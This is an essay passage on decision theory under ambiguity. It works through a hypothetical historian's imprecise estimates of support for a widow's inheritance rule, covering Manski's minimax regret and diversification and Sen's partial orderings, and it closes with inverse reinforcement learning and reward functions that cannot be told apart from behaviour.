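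If a historian's set includes every distribution on q, her lower and upper expectations of support are 12% and 72%, the same as the worst-case bounds.

### Small samples and missing people

A credal set can be wide because the historian has read few entries or because the entries omit most of the town. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, a popular way of learning from counts with a set of priors, deals only with the first problem.

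Each prior in the model acts like s extra opinions added to the data, a share t of which are endorsements. All the priors use the same s, but t can be anything between 0 and 1. If n of N recorded opinions endorse the rule, the expected endorsement rate under a given prior is (n + st)/(N + s). The lower expectation is therefore n/(N + s) and the upper is (n + s)/(N + s). With s = 2 and 30 endorsements in 100 opinions, the range is 30/102 to 32/102, or 0.294 to 0.314.

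| Recorded opinions | Model's range for the propertied men | Range for all adults, nothing assumed about q |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25–41.7% | 10–76.7% |
| 100 | 29.4–31.4% | 11.8–72.5% |
| 1,000 | 29.9–30.1% | 12.0–72.1% |
| Unlimited | 30% | 12–72% |

The interval in the middle column narrows toward 30% as the data grow. A historian who takes it as a range for the whole town would become more and more certain of a figure that ignores 60% of the adults. The mistake would be in applying the model to the whole town, because the model assumes that all the observations come from the population of interest. But the interval looks cautious, and a reader may suppose that it covers every kind of doubt. In the last column, the historian applies the model to the men and lets q take any value. Reading more entries then narrows the interval by a few points at first and by almost nothing later.

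### When the reason for a gap is unknown

Somebody may also have created gaps in the archive deliberately. De Cooman and Zaffalon illustrate the problem with a medical test that is always right. Before the test, a patient has a 99% chance of being healthy. The result then goes missing. The chance is still 99% only if results are missing at random. The patient is certainly ill if the clinic loses only positive results, and certainly healthy if it loses only negative ones. Someone who knows nothing about how results go missing can only say that the chance that the patient is healthy is between 0 and 100%.

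In 1985 the statistician Glenn Shafer pointed out that correct updating requires knowing the protocol, the process that determines what a person gets to see, and that in practice we do not always have one. De Cooman and Zaffalon's conservative updating rule is for those cases. It allows every possible process, applies Bayes' rule under each one and reports the range of results. They show that when the process is unknown, ignoring it is safe only if the values that could have produced the observation could not have produced any other.

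Suppose the historian knows that 30% of the propertied men endorsed the norm and finds one man's opinion left blank in the clerk's book. The man endorsed the norm if the clerk left out only endorsers because the landlord disliked it, but not if the clerk left out only opponents. Under the conservative updating rule, the probability that the man endorsed the norm goes from 30% to anything between 0 and 100%.

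This is very cautious, and a historian often knows why some of the gaps exist. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) combines the two approaches, using ordinary updating for data missing for harmless reasons and conservative updating for the rest. Suppose the clerk's book once had 400 entries and damp destroyed 100 of them at random. In the other 300, the clerk left 50 opinions blank, and 75 of the 250 legible opinions endorse the rule.

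| Treatment of the gaps | Endorsement among the 400 men |
|---|---|
| All gaps are random | 30% |
| Damp is random, the clerk's reasons are unknown | 25–42% |
| Nothing is known about any gap | 19–56% |

The middle row is based on the assumption that the 300 surviving entries are representative of all 400. Between 75 and 125 of these 300 men endorsed the rule. One advantage of conservative updating is that later information about the clerk can narrow the range but never contradict it. For the women and servants who have no entry, conservative updating gives the worst-case answer for q.

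### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities. He begins with an apparent counterexample, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No exact probability seems right for the next object being toothpaste, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems to fit the evidence better.

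Elga then offers two bets in quick succession. Applied to the town, the first loses $10 if a majority would have endorsed the rule and wins $15 if not. The second wins $15 if a majority would have endorsed it and loses $10 if not. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain, so refusing both is foolish. A person with an exact probability never refuses both, because the first bet is attractive when the probability is below 60% and the second when it is above 40%. But for someone whose probability runs from 10% to 80%, each bet looks optional on its own, and many of the rules that philosophers and economists have proposed allow her to refuse both.

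She could avoid this by betting as if her probability were the midpoint, 45%. Elga replies that if the evidence doesn't support an exact probability, it would be odd if it determined exact betting prices. Another suggestion is that refusing the first bet narrows her range to between 60% and 80%, so that she will take the second. But she would then have become more confident, without reading any new documents, that the town supported widows.

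She might instead keep her range and plan to take the second bet if she refuses the first, or judge the two choices together as a sequence. Elga compares her with someone offered only the second bet. Both have the same beliefs, face the same payoffs and care only about money, so he thinks rationality can't require different choices of them. Some philosophers answer that people who stick to their plans do better by their own standards, and that this is itself a reason to follow the plan.

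Two years later, Elga withdrew part of his argument. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he accepts that a person who judges each option by its lowest expected payoff will not refuse both bets. She foresees that if she takes the first, she will also take the second, because that turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. If she refuses the first, she will refuse the second too and gain nothing. So she takes both. However, a person who follows this rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

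Other philosophers reject the argument more broadly. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the problem disappears if imprecise belief is a kind of vagueness.

Elga's example is a good reason to consider related decisions together, but a much weaker reason for a historian to publish an exact probability. Elga himself says that the same evidence may permit several exact probabilities, so one historian could rationally give the majority a 20% chance and another could give it 80%. Even if every reader ought to have an exact probability, a report written for all of them has to show that the archive is compatible with both probabilities.

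### Evidence that widens the range

Learning something can turn an exact probability into a range, an effect known as dilation. The Monty Hall puzzle, which De Cooman and Zaffalon analyse, is a simple case. A car is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and Monty, the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Before he opened it, the chance that the car was behind door 1 was one third. The usual answer is that it is still one third, but this assumes that Monty chooses at random when both of the other doors hide goats.

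Suppose nobody knows how Monty chooses. Let r be the chance that he opens door 2 when the car is behind door 1. If he opens door 2, the chance that the car is behind door 1 is r/(1 + r), which can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. The range is the same if he opens door 3. The contestant therefore knows in advance that whichever door Monty opens, her probability that the car is behind door 1 will go from exactly 1/3 to a range. A steward who knows what is in a manor's chests and decides which ones to open for a visiting historian creates the same difficulty.

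Critics find it absurd that evidence should predictably make someone less certain. The reply is that she never knew Monty's habits, but they had no bearing on her beliefs until he opened a door. Her new beliefs are also consistent with her old ones. If r is 1, for example, Monty opens door 2 two-thirds of the time, leaving a chance of one half that the prize is behind her door, and door 3 one-third of the time, leaving a chance of zero. For every r, the weighted average is one third, which was her original probability.

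Dilation can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose the contestant holds a ticket that pays £30 if the car is behind door 1. The ticket is worth £10 to her before Monty opens a door. Afterwards its lowest expected value is zero, so she will sell it for £1 if she judges options by their lowest expected payoff. If she foresees this, she will pay nearly £9 not to see which door he opens. She would do better to decide beforehand to keep the ticket whichever door he opens, a plan worth £10 for every value of r. A historian can similarly decide how she will treat a steward's selection before she sees what is in it, and ask how he made it.

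### Starting from complete ignorance

A more serious objection is that a person who begins with complete ignorance can never learn anything, a problem called inertia. Suppose the historian finds letters from 100 of the unrecorded adults, chosen at random, and 60 of them endorse the rule. She ought to conclude that q is near 60%. But if her credal set contains every distribution on q, some of those distributions put almost all their probability near 0 and others near 1. However many letters she finds, some priors are so concentrated that the letters barely change them, and the range for q remains 0 to 1. Piatti and colleagues report that Walley proved a very general version of this result.

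His solution was near-ignorance, a set of priors that is completely uninformative about the next opinion but leaves out the distributions that data change least. The imprecise Dirichlet model, for example, starts with a range of 0 to 1, and after the 100 letters it gives 60/102 to 62/102, or 59% to 61%.

Piatti and colleagues found that this solution is fragile. They distinguish the fact of interest, such as what a servant thought, from the observation of it, such as what the historian reads in her letter. If any letter could be misleading, even with a tiny probability, near-ignorance can stop the historian from learning anything. The Dirichlet priors include some that are almost certain hardly anyone endorsed the rule. A single endorsement discredits the most extreme of these when letters are always right, but when letters can be wrong, all 60 endorsements can be explained as errors under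 such a prior, and the range returns to 0 to 1. This is a realistic worry because scribes and interviewers altered many historical records.

The historian can avoid this problem by accepting slightly stronger starting beliefs, as Piatti and colleagues recommend. If she excludes priors under which she would expect fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the unrecorded to endorse the rule, and errors are rare, her estimate from the letters is again roughly 59% to 61%. She has to defend those limits, but they hardly affect the result.

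Giacomini and Kitagawa's division of the prior leads to much the same advice. Because the letters are direct evidence about q, data can now revise our beliefs about it, and an ordinary prior is enough. Complete ignorance is appropriate only for quantities the evidence still can't inform, such as the opinions these women would have formed after a freer upbringing. Inertia is acceptable for those quantities, because nothing in the letters could justify revising our beliefs about them.

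### Probabilities for rival accounts of fairness

A historian who uses probabilities for q might also use them for fairness, for example by giving each of the three procedures a probability of one third.

| Procedure | Expected support, uniform prior on q | Chance of a majority, uniform prior on q | Expected support, mean of q from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every adult counts equally | 42% | 37% | 30–54% |
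| The two groups have equal weight | 40% | 30% | 30–50% |
| Only the unrecorded decide | 50% | 50% | 30–70% |

With a uniform prior on q, the average chance of a majority is 39%, but it is hard to say what this is a chance of. Although a newly found court book could in principle settle a bet on q, no discovery could settle a bet on whether equal counting is the fair procedure. Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and a procedure's fairness doesn't make any document more or less likely to exist. The weights on procedures would therefore be another prior that evidence can't revise.

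Some philosophers assign probabilities to moral theories, and a person who is unsure which procedure is fair may lean towards one of them. De Cooman and Zaffalon describe an interpretation of credal sets that would suit her, in which one ideal distribution exists and the set contains the candidates for it, though they do not make this assumption themselves. Her weights can express doubt about which account of fairness is correct only if exactly one is correct, rather than several being equally acceptable.

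Piatti and colleagues mention a similar contrast between hidden variables. Some, such as a patient's health, exist whether or not anyone observes them, while others, such as the state of the economy, may be products of the human mind. What a servant thought in 1650 is a fact the historian does not know, but the fair way to weigh her opinion against her master's may not be a fact of that kind.

Even someone confident that one account is correct has little reason to put her own weights into a report for others, because most readers who disagree about fairness already have their own views.

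Allowing every possible set of weights avoids having to choose one, but it merges the ranges in the last column into one range from 30% to 70%, and merging ranges loses information. The historian can instead use a credal set for the facts and list the procedures without weights.

Such a list makes agreement easy to see. Manski recommends looking for a "domain of consensus" among researchers who hold different assumptions, and the same approach works for readers with different views of fairness. If further evidence showed that the mean of q was at most 0.45, expected support would be at most 39%, 37.5% and 45% under the three procedures. All three groups of readers could then agree that expected support was below half.

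## Choosing an action when several norms remain possible

Agreement across the identified set can determine what to do as well as what to believe. Suppose a judge must decide who inherits a house and wants to follow the rule the town would have endorsed under a fair procedure. If every level of support in the identified set favours the same decision, he doesn't need to know which one is correct.

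Let θ (theta) be the share of all adults who would have endorsed the widow's rule. Enforcing the rule has value θ. Not enforcing it leaves the house to the eldest son under the existing law and has value 1 − θ. This assumes that every opponent of the rule was content with the existing law, and that all views count equally, however strongly held. If the unrecorded adults endorsed the rule at least as often as the propertied men, θ lies between 0.30 and 0.72. Enforcing is better when θ is above 0.5 and worse when it is below, so this range doesn't determine which action is better.

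For a different rule, the range might be enough to decide. Suppose better records showed that between 60% and 95% of adults would have let a widow stay until after the harvest. Enforcing that rule has a value of at least 0.60 and not enforcing it at most 0.40, so the judge can enforce it without more information.

### Partial orderings

Amartya Sen has defended this way of choosing for decades. It produces a partial ordering, in which one option ranks above another if it is better from every reasonable point of view, and otherwise the two stay unranked. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) says that comparisons of different people's well-being may be only partial, often resting on the intersection of several points of view, but can still make a major difference to social judgments.

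Piggins and Salles (2007) give an example, based on Sen's earlier work, in which one person is better off in situation X and another in situation Y. A planner who requires unanimity can't rank the two. But if X is much better for the first person and only slightly worse for the second, the planner may reasonably prefer X. In the town, a year's grace in the house might be worth 10 to a widow and cost her son 1. Any judge who gives the son's interests less than ten times the weight of hers will grant it. If it cost the son 8, judges who give his interests more than 1.25 times the weight of hers would refuse, and a group that disagreed about whether to grant it couldn't rank the options.

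Economists are still developing the formal theory of incomplete rankings. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) study such rankings in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, for problems such as pandemics and climate policy, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. They build on a type of representation in which a policy ranks at least as high as another only if it scores at least as high on every function in a set.

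Partial agreement can be enough for large reforms. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, points out that Adam Smith, Condorcet and Mary Wollstonecraft all argued for abolishing slavery. He imagines that Smith would have wanted more room for markets afterwards than Wollstonecraft, but they could agree that slavery had to end without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would look like.

Sen also doubts that people in Rawls's original position would all choose the same principles. Even without knowing their own interests, they could disagree about how much economic equality is worth compared with personal liberty. Rawls accepted in a late book that many considerations would count for and against each conception of justice, and Sen complains that Rawls said little about how his theory would then work. If Sen is right, even a fully specified fair procedure might leave several norms possible,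 and support for the widow's rule behind the veil need not be 0 or 100%.

The method's weak point is choosing which points of view to include. Adding one can only remove comparisons from the ordering. If the slaveholder's view counted as reasonable, the agreement on abolition would disappear. Sen requires ethical arguments to survive impartial scrutiny, which excludes views that merely serve their holder's interests. But people can dispute whether a particular view merely serves those interests.

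### A best option and an unbeaten one

Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. He imagines a man, Ashraf, who can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may think as hard as anyone could and still find that neither choice is at least as good as the other, in which case both are maximal but neither is optimal. He can still rank both above many worse outcomes, such as the destruction of all of Iraq, so he has good reason to choose one of the two.

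Sen tells the story of Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't work out which of two haystacks was better, though either was better than starving. The judge is in a similar position if he can also lock the house until historians settle the question. Suppose a locked house is worth 0.10, since nobody can live in it. Enforcing is worth at least 0.30 and not enforcing at least 0.28, so both are better than locking the house for every possible θ.

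Sen distinguishes tentative incompleteness, which more information or thought could remove, from assertive incompleteness, which remains after the reasoning is finished. Uncertainty about θ looks tentative, because more letters might be found. Disagreement about how to weigh two unequal groups may be assertive. But Sen also allows for gaps in information that nobody can fill in practice, and a burnt archive may leave such a gap.

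### Decision rules

A judge who knows only that two options are maximal still needs a way to pick one. Manski's *Treatment under Ambiguity* describes the general problem as choosing among known actions when the function that scores them could be any member of a set. This description fits a judge who is unsure what the town would have valued, and an AI system that is unsure what its user wants. Most of Manski's applications concern uncertainty about treatment outcomes in medicine and public policy, so applying his rules to norms is an extrapolation.

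An option is dominated if another is at least as good for every possible θ and better for at least one. Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated option. Not enforcing is dominated in the harvest example, but neither option is dominated in the widow's case.

Two further rules use the judge's credal set, which here contains every probability distribution for θ on the interval from 0.30 to 0.72. Under maximality, he keeps an option unless some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Under Levi's rule of E-admissibility, he keeps an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution. Both rules let him enforce or not enforce, because some distributions have a mean above 0.5 and others below it.

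The rules can give different answers when there are more than two options. Suppose the judge could also split the house, giving the widow half the rooms for life, and that this is worth 0.45 whatever θ is. Splitting is maximal, because enforcing could be worth as little as 0.30 and not enforcing as little as 0.28. But it isn't E-admissible, because no distribution makes it the best choice. If the mean of θ is 0.5 or more, enforcing is worth at least 0.5, and if the mean is below 0.5, not enforcing is worth more than 0.5.

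Maximin and minimax regret usually lead to a single choice. Under maximin, the judge compares the lowest value each option could have, which is 0.30 for enforcing and 0.28 for not enforcing, so he enforces. Under minimax regret, he compares the most each option could fall short of the better one. Enforcing has its largest regret, 0.40, if θ is 0.30, because enforcing is then worth 0.30 and not enforcing is worth 0.70. Not enforcing has its largest regret, 0.44, if θ is 0.72, because it is then worth 0.28 and enforcing is worth 0.72. Enforcing has the smaller maximum regret, so he enforces under this rule too.

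| Rule | θ from 0.30 to 0.72 | θ from 0.12 to 0.72 | θ from 0.30 to 0.72, house can be split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Excludes neither option | Excludes neither option | Excludes no option |
| Maximality | Either | Either | Any of the three |
| E-admissibility | Either | Either | Enforce or don't |
| Maximin | Enforce | Don't enforce | Split |
| Minimax regret | Enforce (0.40 against 0.44) | Don't enforce (0.44 against 0.76) | Split (0.27) |

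The choice reverses under the worst-case bounds in the middle column. If θ could be as low as 0.12, the maximum regret of enforcing rises to 0.76, while the maximum regret of not enforcing stays at 0.44. The archive is the same in both cases, so the judge's decision depends on whether he assumes that servants and women endorsed the rule at least as often as propertied men.

Manski warns that people confuse maximin with minimax regret, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases. They agree here because there are two options whose values add up to 1. Under either rule, a judge enforces exactly when the midpoint of the set is above 0.5, so the judge enforces with the narrower set (midpoint 0.51) but not with the worst-case bounds (midpoint 0.42). A judge who treated all values in the set as equally likely would make the same choices.

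A midpoint of 0.51 is a fragile basis for deciding who gets a house. If the propertied men's true endorsement rate was below 28.6% instead of 30%, the midpoint falls below 0.5. With only 200 copied opinions, the margin of error is about 6 points, so chance could determine the choice.

The choice also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that making a widow homeless against the town's wishes is twice as bad as wrongly disappointing a son. The maximum regret of not enforcing then doubles to 0.88, while that of enforcing is 0.76, so the judge enforces even with the worst-case bounds. This weighting needs to be justified, as the interval does.

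Changing the account of fairness can also reverse the choice of action. If unrecorded people endorsed the rule at least as often as the propertied men did, the maximum regrets are as follows.

| Procedure | Possible support | Enforcing | Not enforcing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every adult counts equally | 0.30–0.72 | 0.40 | 0.44 | Enforce |
| The two groups have equal weight | 0.30–0.65 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Don't enforce |
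| Only the unrecorded decide | 0.30–1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | Enforce |

### Enforcing the rule in some cases

A court that hears many similar disputes can enforce the widow's rule in some, chosen at random, and let the son inherit in the rest. Manski (2009), in *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture*, proposes this kind of diversification for planners who don't know which treatment is better. Investors do the same when they buy shares in several companies because they don't know which one will do well.

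Let δ be the share of cases in which the court enforces the rule. If θ is 0.72, the court loses 0.44 in each of the other cases, so its average regret is 0.44 × (1 − δ). If θ is 0.30, it loses 0.40 in each case where it enforces, so its average regret is 0.40 × δ. Raising δ reduces one and increases the other, and the maximum is smallest when they are equal:

δ = 0.44 / (0.40 + 0.44) = 0.52.

Enforcing in 52% of cases gives a maximum regret of 0.21, about half that of enforcing in all of them. With the worst-case bounds, the court enforces in 37% of cases and the maximum regret is 0.28.

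The exact share of cases in which the court enforces depends on the decision rule. Under maximin, the court would enforce in half the cases, which guarantees a value of 0.5 whatever θ is. A court that maximised expected value would enforce in all cases or none unless the mean of θ was exactly 0.5. Under minimax regret, the court would enforce in some cases but not others for many ways of measuring value. For example, a court particularly keen to avoid very low values might use the logarithm of the value, and by Manski's formula for this case it would still enforce in 52% of cases.

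Diversification also makes the decision less sensitive to small errors. If the propertied men's endorsement was 24% rather than 30%, the court would enforce in 43% of cases, and if it was 36%, in 64%. Between the same two rates, a court that treats every case the same way would switch from enforcing in none to enforcing in all.

One objection to diversification is that courts must treat like cases alike. Two widows with identical claims would leave court on the same day, one with a house and one without. Manski says that nobody minds when investors diversify, but that he has found the idea controversial for treatments given to people. He answers that the principle can be interpreted in two ways. Diversification satisfies it before the lottery, when everyone has the same chance of each treatment, but violates it afterwards, when people have received different treatments. He accepts that a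 planner who only adds up welfare does not address this concern.

The answer is more convincing for medicine than for law. A patient who gets the worse of two drugs can accept that nobody knew which was worse, but a widow who loses her house by lot can reasonably ask the judge for a reason, and he has none that distinguishes her from her neighbour. Couples also need to know the law when they plan for old age. A majority of the town might have endorsed either rule, but perhaps nobody would have endorsed a lottery.

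The judge can account for this objection by subtracting a penalty for unequal treatment. If unequal treatment reduces the value of every decision by c, the maximum regret of diversification is 0.21 + c, which is less than the 0.40 for always enforcing as long as c is below 0.19.

Splitting each house may be better. Its maximum regret is 0.27, only 0.06 more than the lottery's, and it treats every widow alike. A court that dislikes unequal treatment even moderately should therefore prefer it. If half a house were worth exactly half as much as a whole one, splitting would be worth 0.5 and the difference would almost disappear. Freeman, Shah and Vaish, in *Best of Both Worlds*, consider the related problem of dividing indivisible goods fairly. A lottery can ensure that nobody prefers another person's chances, but a definite allocation may only come close to this ideal. They look for lotteries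 that are fair beforehand and whose every outcome is approximately fair.

A judge with one case is more like a doctor with one patient than a health agency. Manski assumes that the doctor has to choose a single treatment, whereas the agency can divide its patients between several. He studied drugs for which higher doses work better but have more side effects, and found that a doctor following minimax regret sometimes chooses a dose that no trial has tested. Similarly, splitting the house can be reasonable even though nobody in the archive proposed it.

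### Paying for an enquiry

The same calculation gives the most the court should pay for the historian to learn θ exactly before it acts. With that enquiry, the court would always make the right decision and lose only the cost of the enquiry. Without it, the lowest maximum regret the court can achieve is 0.21, so under minimax regret the enquiry is worth up to 0.21 per case. If the court values a decision that everyone endorses at £100, it should pay up to £21 for one case, or up to £2,100 for 100 similar cases, because the same enquiry would apply to all of them.

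The enquiry is worth more to a court that must treat every case the same way, up to 0.40 if its only choices are to enforce or not and up to 0.27 if it can split houses. For a court that considers all values of θ from 0.30 to 0.72 equally likely and wants the highest expected value, the enquiry is worth only about 0.10, because the court's decision would be worth 0.61 on average if it knew θ and 0.51 if it didn't. Under minimax regret, the court values protection against the worst case, however unlikely that case is.

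Most enquiries only narrow the range. If an enquiry leaves an interval of width w, the maximum regret with diversification is at most w/2, with equality when the interval is centred on 0.5. A magistrate's letter that places support between 37% and 59.5% leaves a width of 0.225. Before reading the letter, a court that knew only this width could expect a maximum regret of at most about 0.11. The letter is therefore worth up to about 0.10.

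Sen warns that when a decision is due, advice to find more information evades the question of what to do now. Besides the historian's wages, a three-year enquiry places a burden on whoever has to live in the house in the meantime.

### Acting in stages

How easily the court can reverse a decision may matter more than the bounds do. Suppose letters that will reveal θ are due in a year, and a year's use of the house is a tenth of the value of the decision. If the widow stays for the year and θ turns out to be 0.30, the court loses 0.04, a tenth of 0.40, and can then give the house to the son. If it gives him the house now and he sells it, the loss could be 0.44, because the widow can't get the house back. Letting her stay is much safer, and it remains safer under the worst-case bounds, where the losses are 0.076 and 0.44, although those bounds favoured not enforcing when the decision was final.

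This argument depends on the letters arriving and the son being able to wait. If the letters never arrive, the temporary arrangement becomes permanent and the full regret returns. If the son has a family to house and would emigrate, neither decision is easy to reverse.

Manski combines diversification with learning in what he calls adaptive diversification. A planner treats a series of groups, randomly dividing each between the treatments. The planner learns from the results which treatment works better and adjusts the shares for the next group. At every stage the planner minimises maximum regret using the information available, so nobody has to accept a worse expected treatment for the benefit of later patients. Dividing people helps the planner learn, as in an ordinary experiment, but it also guards against giving everyone the worse treatment, which would be useful even if nobody learned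 anything. Manski and Rachel Cassidy have suggested the approach for diagnosing and treating tuberculosis in developing countries.

Such trials are less informative about norms. A town that tried both inheritance rules would learn how many widows became destitute and how many farms failed, but not what its seventeenth-century servants would have endorsed. The results matter only if the servants' views depended on consequences that the trial can measure, or if the fair procedure includes experience of living under the rule.

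Asking widows whether they are satisfied could also mislead the court. Sen, who worked on a survey of Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine, noticed that widows hardly ever reported poor health, while widowers often complained of it. A court that counted complaints might conclude that widows were content without their houses, so it would do better to count how many were hungry or homeless.

### Doing nothing

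If a judge abstains out of caution until the evidence is better, the existing law usually stays in force and the son gets the house. Abstaining then has the same value as not enforcing, 1 − θ, and the same maximum regret of 0.44. It also leaves in place the norm that propertied men made without consulting anyone else.

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, gives two reasons why the act of choosing matters. First, people may have to choose before they have finished judging, as the judge does here. Second, people care about how a choice came about and who made it. This second reason offers some support for abstaining, because an outside judge who imposes a reconstructed rule does something different from a town that adopts the rule itself.

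That is a legitimate consideration, but the judge has to say how much it counts. Suppose imposing the rule from outside reduces the value of enforcing it by k. The maximum regret of enforcing rises to 0.40 + k, and that of not enforcing falls to 0.44 − k, so the judge should not enforce the rule if k exceeds 0.02. Even a slight preference for leaving things alone is therefore enough to change the decision, and a judge who has that preference without stating it will believe the decision was based on the evidence alone.

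Defenders of existing law can add that people have relied on it. A son may have stayed on the farm for years because he expected to inherit. Changing the rule would harm people like him, but the judge can reduce that harm by applying the new rule only to future marriages. Defenders can also argue that old rules reflect experience that nobody can now reconstruct. This argument is weaker here because the experience was mostly that of the people who benefited from the rule.

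Medical researchers commonly apply a formal version of the same presumption, recommending the existing treatment unless a statistical test shows that a new one is better. They allow a 5% chance of switching when the treatments are equally good, but typically a 10–20% chance of missing a real improvement. Manski and Tetenov objected in 2016 that nothing in the theory of testing justifies these figures, and that the tests ignore how much patients lose from each mistake. Regret counts that loss in the same way for both errors.

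In the town, the presumption would be even stronger. If reformers had to prove that a majority would have endorsed the widow's rule, they would always fail, because the archive covers only 40% of the adults. A presumption in favour of the widow would be just as one-sided, since opponents couldn't use worst-case bounds to prove that the rule lacked a majority.

A court can also change what happens while a dispute is undecided, for example by letting widows stay in their houses until it ends, so that delay no longer favours the heir. If the case concerns a rule for the future, the court could ask the town's present residents to vote under a fair procedure. The result may have a better claim to govern people who are alive now, though it wouldn't show what earlier residents would have wanted.

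### Options that change the answer

Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can change which of the others is best, which many decision theorists find hard to accept. Suppose the judge could also forbid husbands to leave their houses to their widows by will. Some opponents of the widow's rule would like this ban even more than the existing law, so its value falls steadily from 0.80 if θ is 0.30 to 0.17 if θ is 0.72.

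| Option | Value if θ = 0.30 | Value if θ = 0.72 | Maximum regret without the ban | Maximum regret with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce the widow's rule | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Keep the existing law | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Ban bequests to widows | 0.80 | 0.17 | – | 0.55 |

The judge enforces the widow's rule without the ban but keeps the existing law with it, though he has learned nothing new about what the town wanted. If he compared the options two at a time, enforcing the widow's rule would beat each of the others. Maximin doesn't have this problem, because an option's lowest value doesn't depend on what else is available.

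One reply is that regret measures how far the judge falls short of what he could have achieved, and a new option changes what he could have achieved. This is reasonable if the ban is a serious possibility, but it doesn't help if the landlord's lawyer mentions the ban only to make the existing law look moderate. Manski's theory starts from a fixed list of feasible actions. A court can follow it by settling the list before anyone calculates regret and leaving out anything the court has no power to do.

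A list of possible norms can also be too short. Manski notes that decision theory deals only with possibilities the decision maker can name. The unrecorded adults might have wanted something no party to the case has suggested, such as joint ownership from the day of the wedding.

### Losing through a series of choices

Incomplete rankings can also allow a series of permissible choices to end in a worse outcome. Suppose the widow is in the house. The judge can't rank enforcing against not enforcing, so he may give the house to the son. The widow then offers to take it back and pay a fee that reduces the value of enforcing by 0.05. The judge can't rank that against leaving the son there either, so he may agree. The widow now has the house again but has paid the fee, which is worse than the original outcome for every value of θ.

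A person with a complete and consistent ranking of outcomes would not make this mistake. The judge can avoid it without completing his ranking if he never accepts an option that is worse than one he has already given up. Elga would ask why a past choice should matter to someone who cares only about results. A court, at least, has good reason to consider its past choices, because people rely on its decisions.

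Courts already follow precedent, which prevents such reversals and helps them treat like cases alike. But the first decision may have been an arbitrary choice between two unbeaten options. If the judge says openly that the choice was arbitrary, a later court can more easily change course when better evidence appears.

### Widening the set to block change

A landlord who opposes the widow's rule can stop its enforcement without proving that the town opposed it. With the upper end at 0.72, he only has to persuade a judge who uses minimax regret to move the lower end from 0.30 to below 0.28. Reformers can use the same tactic to raise the upper end. Manski lists "conflating science and advocacy", choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion, among the practices that produce false certainty, but people can also choose assumptions that exaggerate doubt for the same purpose.

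Refusing to widen the set is risky, because the landlord may be right. Manski points out that stronger assumptions reduce maximum regret only if they are correct. A court that assumes θ is at least 0.30 and enforces in 52% of cases expects a regret of at most 0.21, but if θ is 0.12, the court's regret is 0.40.

The court can make the tactic less effective by diversifying. Lowering the bottom of the set from 0.30 to 0.12 then reduces the share of cases in which the court enforces the norm from 52% to 37%, rather than from all to none. The court can also require a reason for each extension of the set and ask whether it would extend the other end too. For example, a landlord who says that servants may have resented widows has to accept that servants may also have sympathised with them.

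Manski reports that Elie Tamer has suggested starting from a full model and relaxing its most worrying assumptions. If the parties are hostile, one advantage of starting from the worst-case bounds instead is that nobody can widen them by speculating about what servants and women thought, because the bounds already allow for every possibility. The landlord could still claim that up to 10% of the clerk's entries are false, but that would widen the set equally at both ends, so the midpoint would stay at 0.42 and the judge's choice wouldn't change.

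## AI systems that learn a set of reward functions from behaviour

The judge in the widow's case works from stated opinions, but developers of AI systems often have only a record of what people did, and want a system to infer from it what those people were trying to achieve. One method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to every action in every situation, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

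Economists worked on the same problem separately, for example to learn what workers want from the job offers they accept. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, under standard assumptions, the economists' model and a leading machine-learning model predict exactly the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, hills, safety and scenery. It improved route quality by 16–24%.

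A system could copy what people do if circumstances never changed, but a reward function helps it predict what they would do under a new rule. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The study inferred what car owners wanted and used this to predict the effects of lower taxes, although past taxes had hardly varied.

A historian might try to predict in the same way what widows would have done under fairer laws. Inferring a norm from that prediction would be an extrapolation, because a reward function describes what a person wants for herself. For example, a widow may want the house and still endorse the rule that gives it to her son.

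### Different rewards, identical behaviour

Suppose a widow lives either in her late husband's house or in a cottage, and each year she can stay or move to the other. An observer sees that she always moves from the cottage to the house and then stays there. She may enjoy living in the house (the residence reward), or she may be indifferent to living there but enjoy moving in and hate the thought of leaving (the arrival reward).

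| | Cottage: wait | Cottage: move to the house | House: stay | House: leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residence reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Arrival reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

This example assumes that she cares half as much about each year as about the one before. Under the residence reward, living in the house for good is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2. Moving from the cottage is worth 1, because she starts to enjoy the house a year later, and waiting a year before moving is worth 0.5. Under the arrival reward, moving is worth 1 immediately and waiting a year first is worth 0.5. Once she is in the house, staying is better than leaving by 1.5 under both rewards. Her options differ in value by the same amounts under both, so the observer could watch her for a century without learning which reward function is hers.

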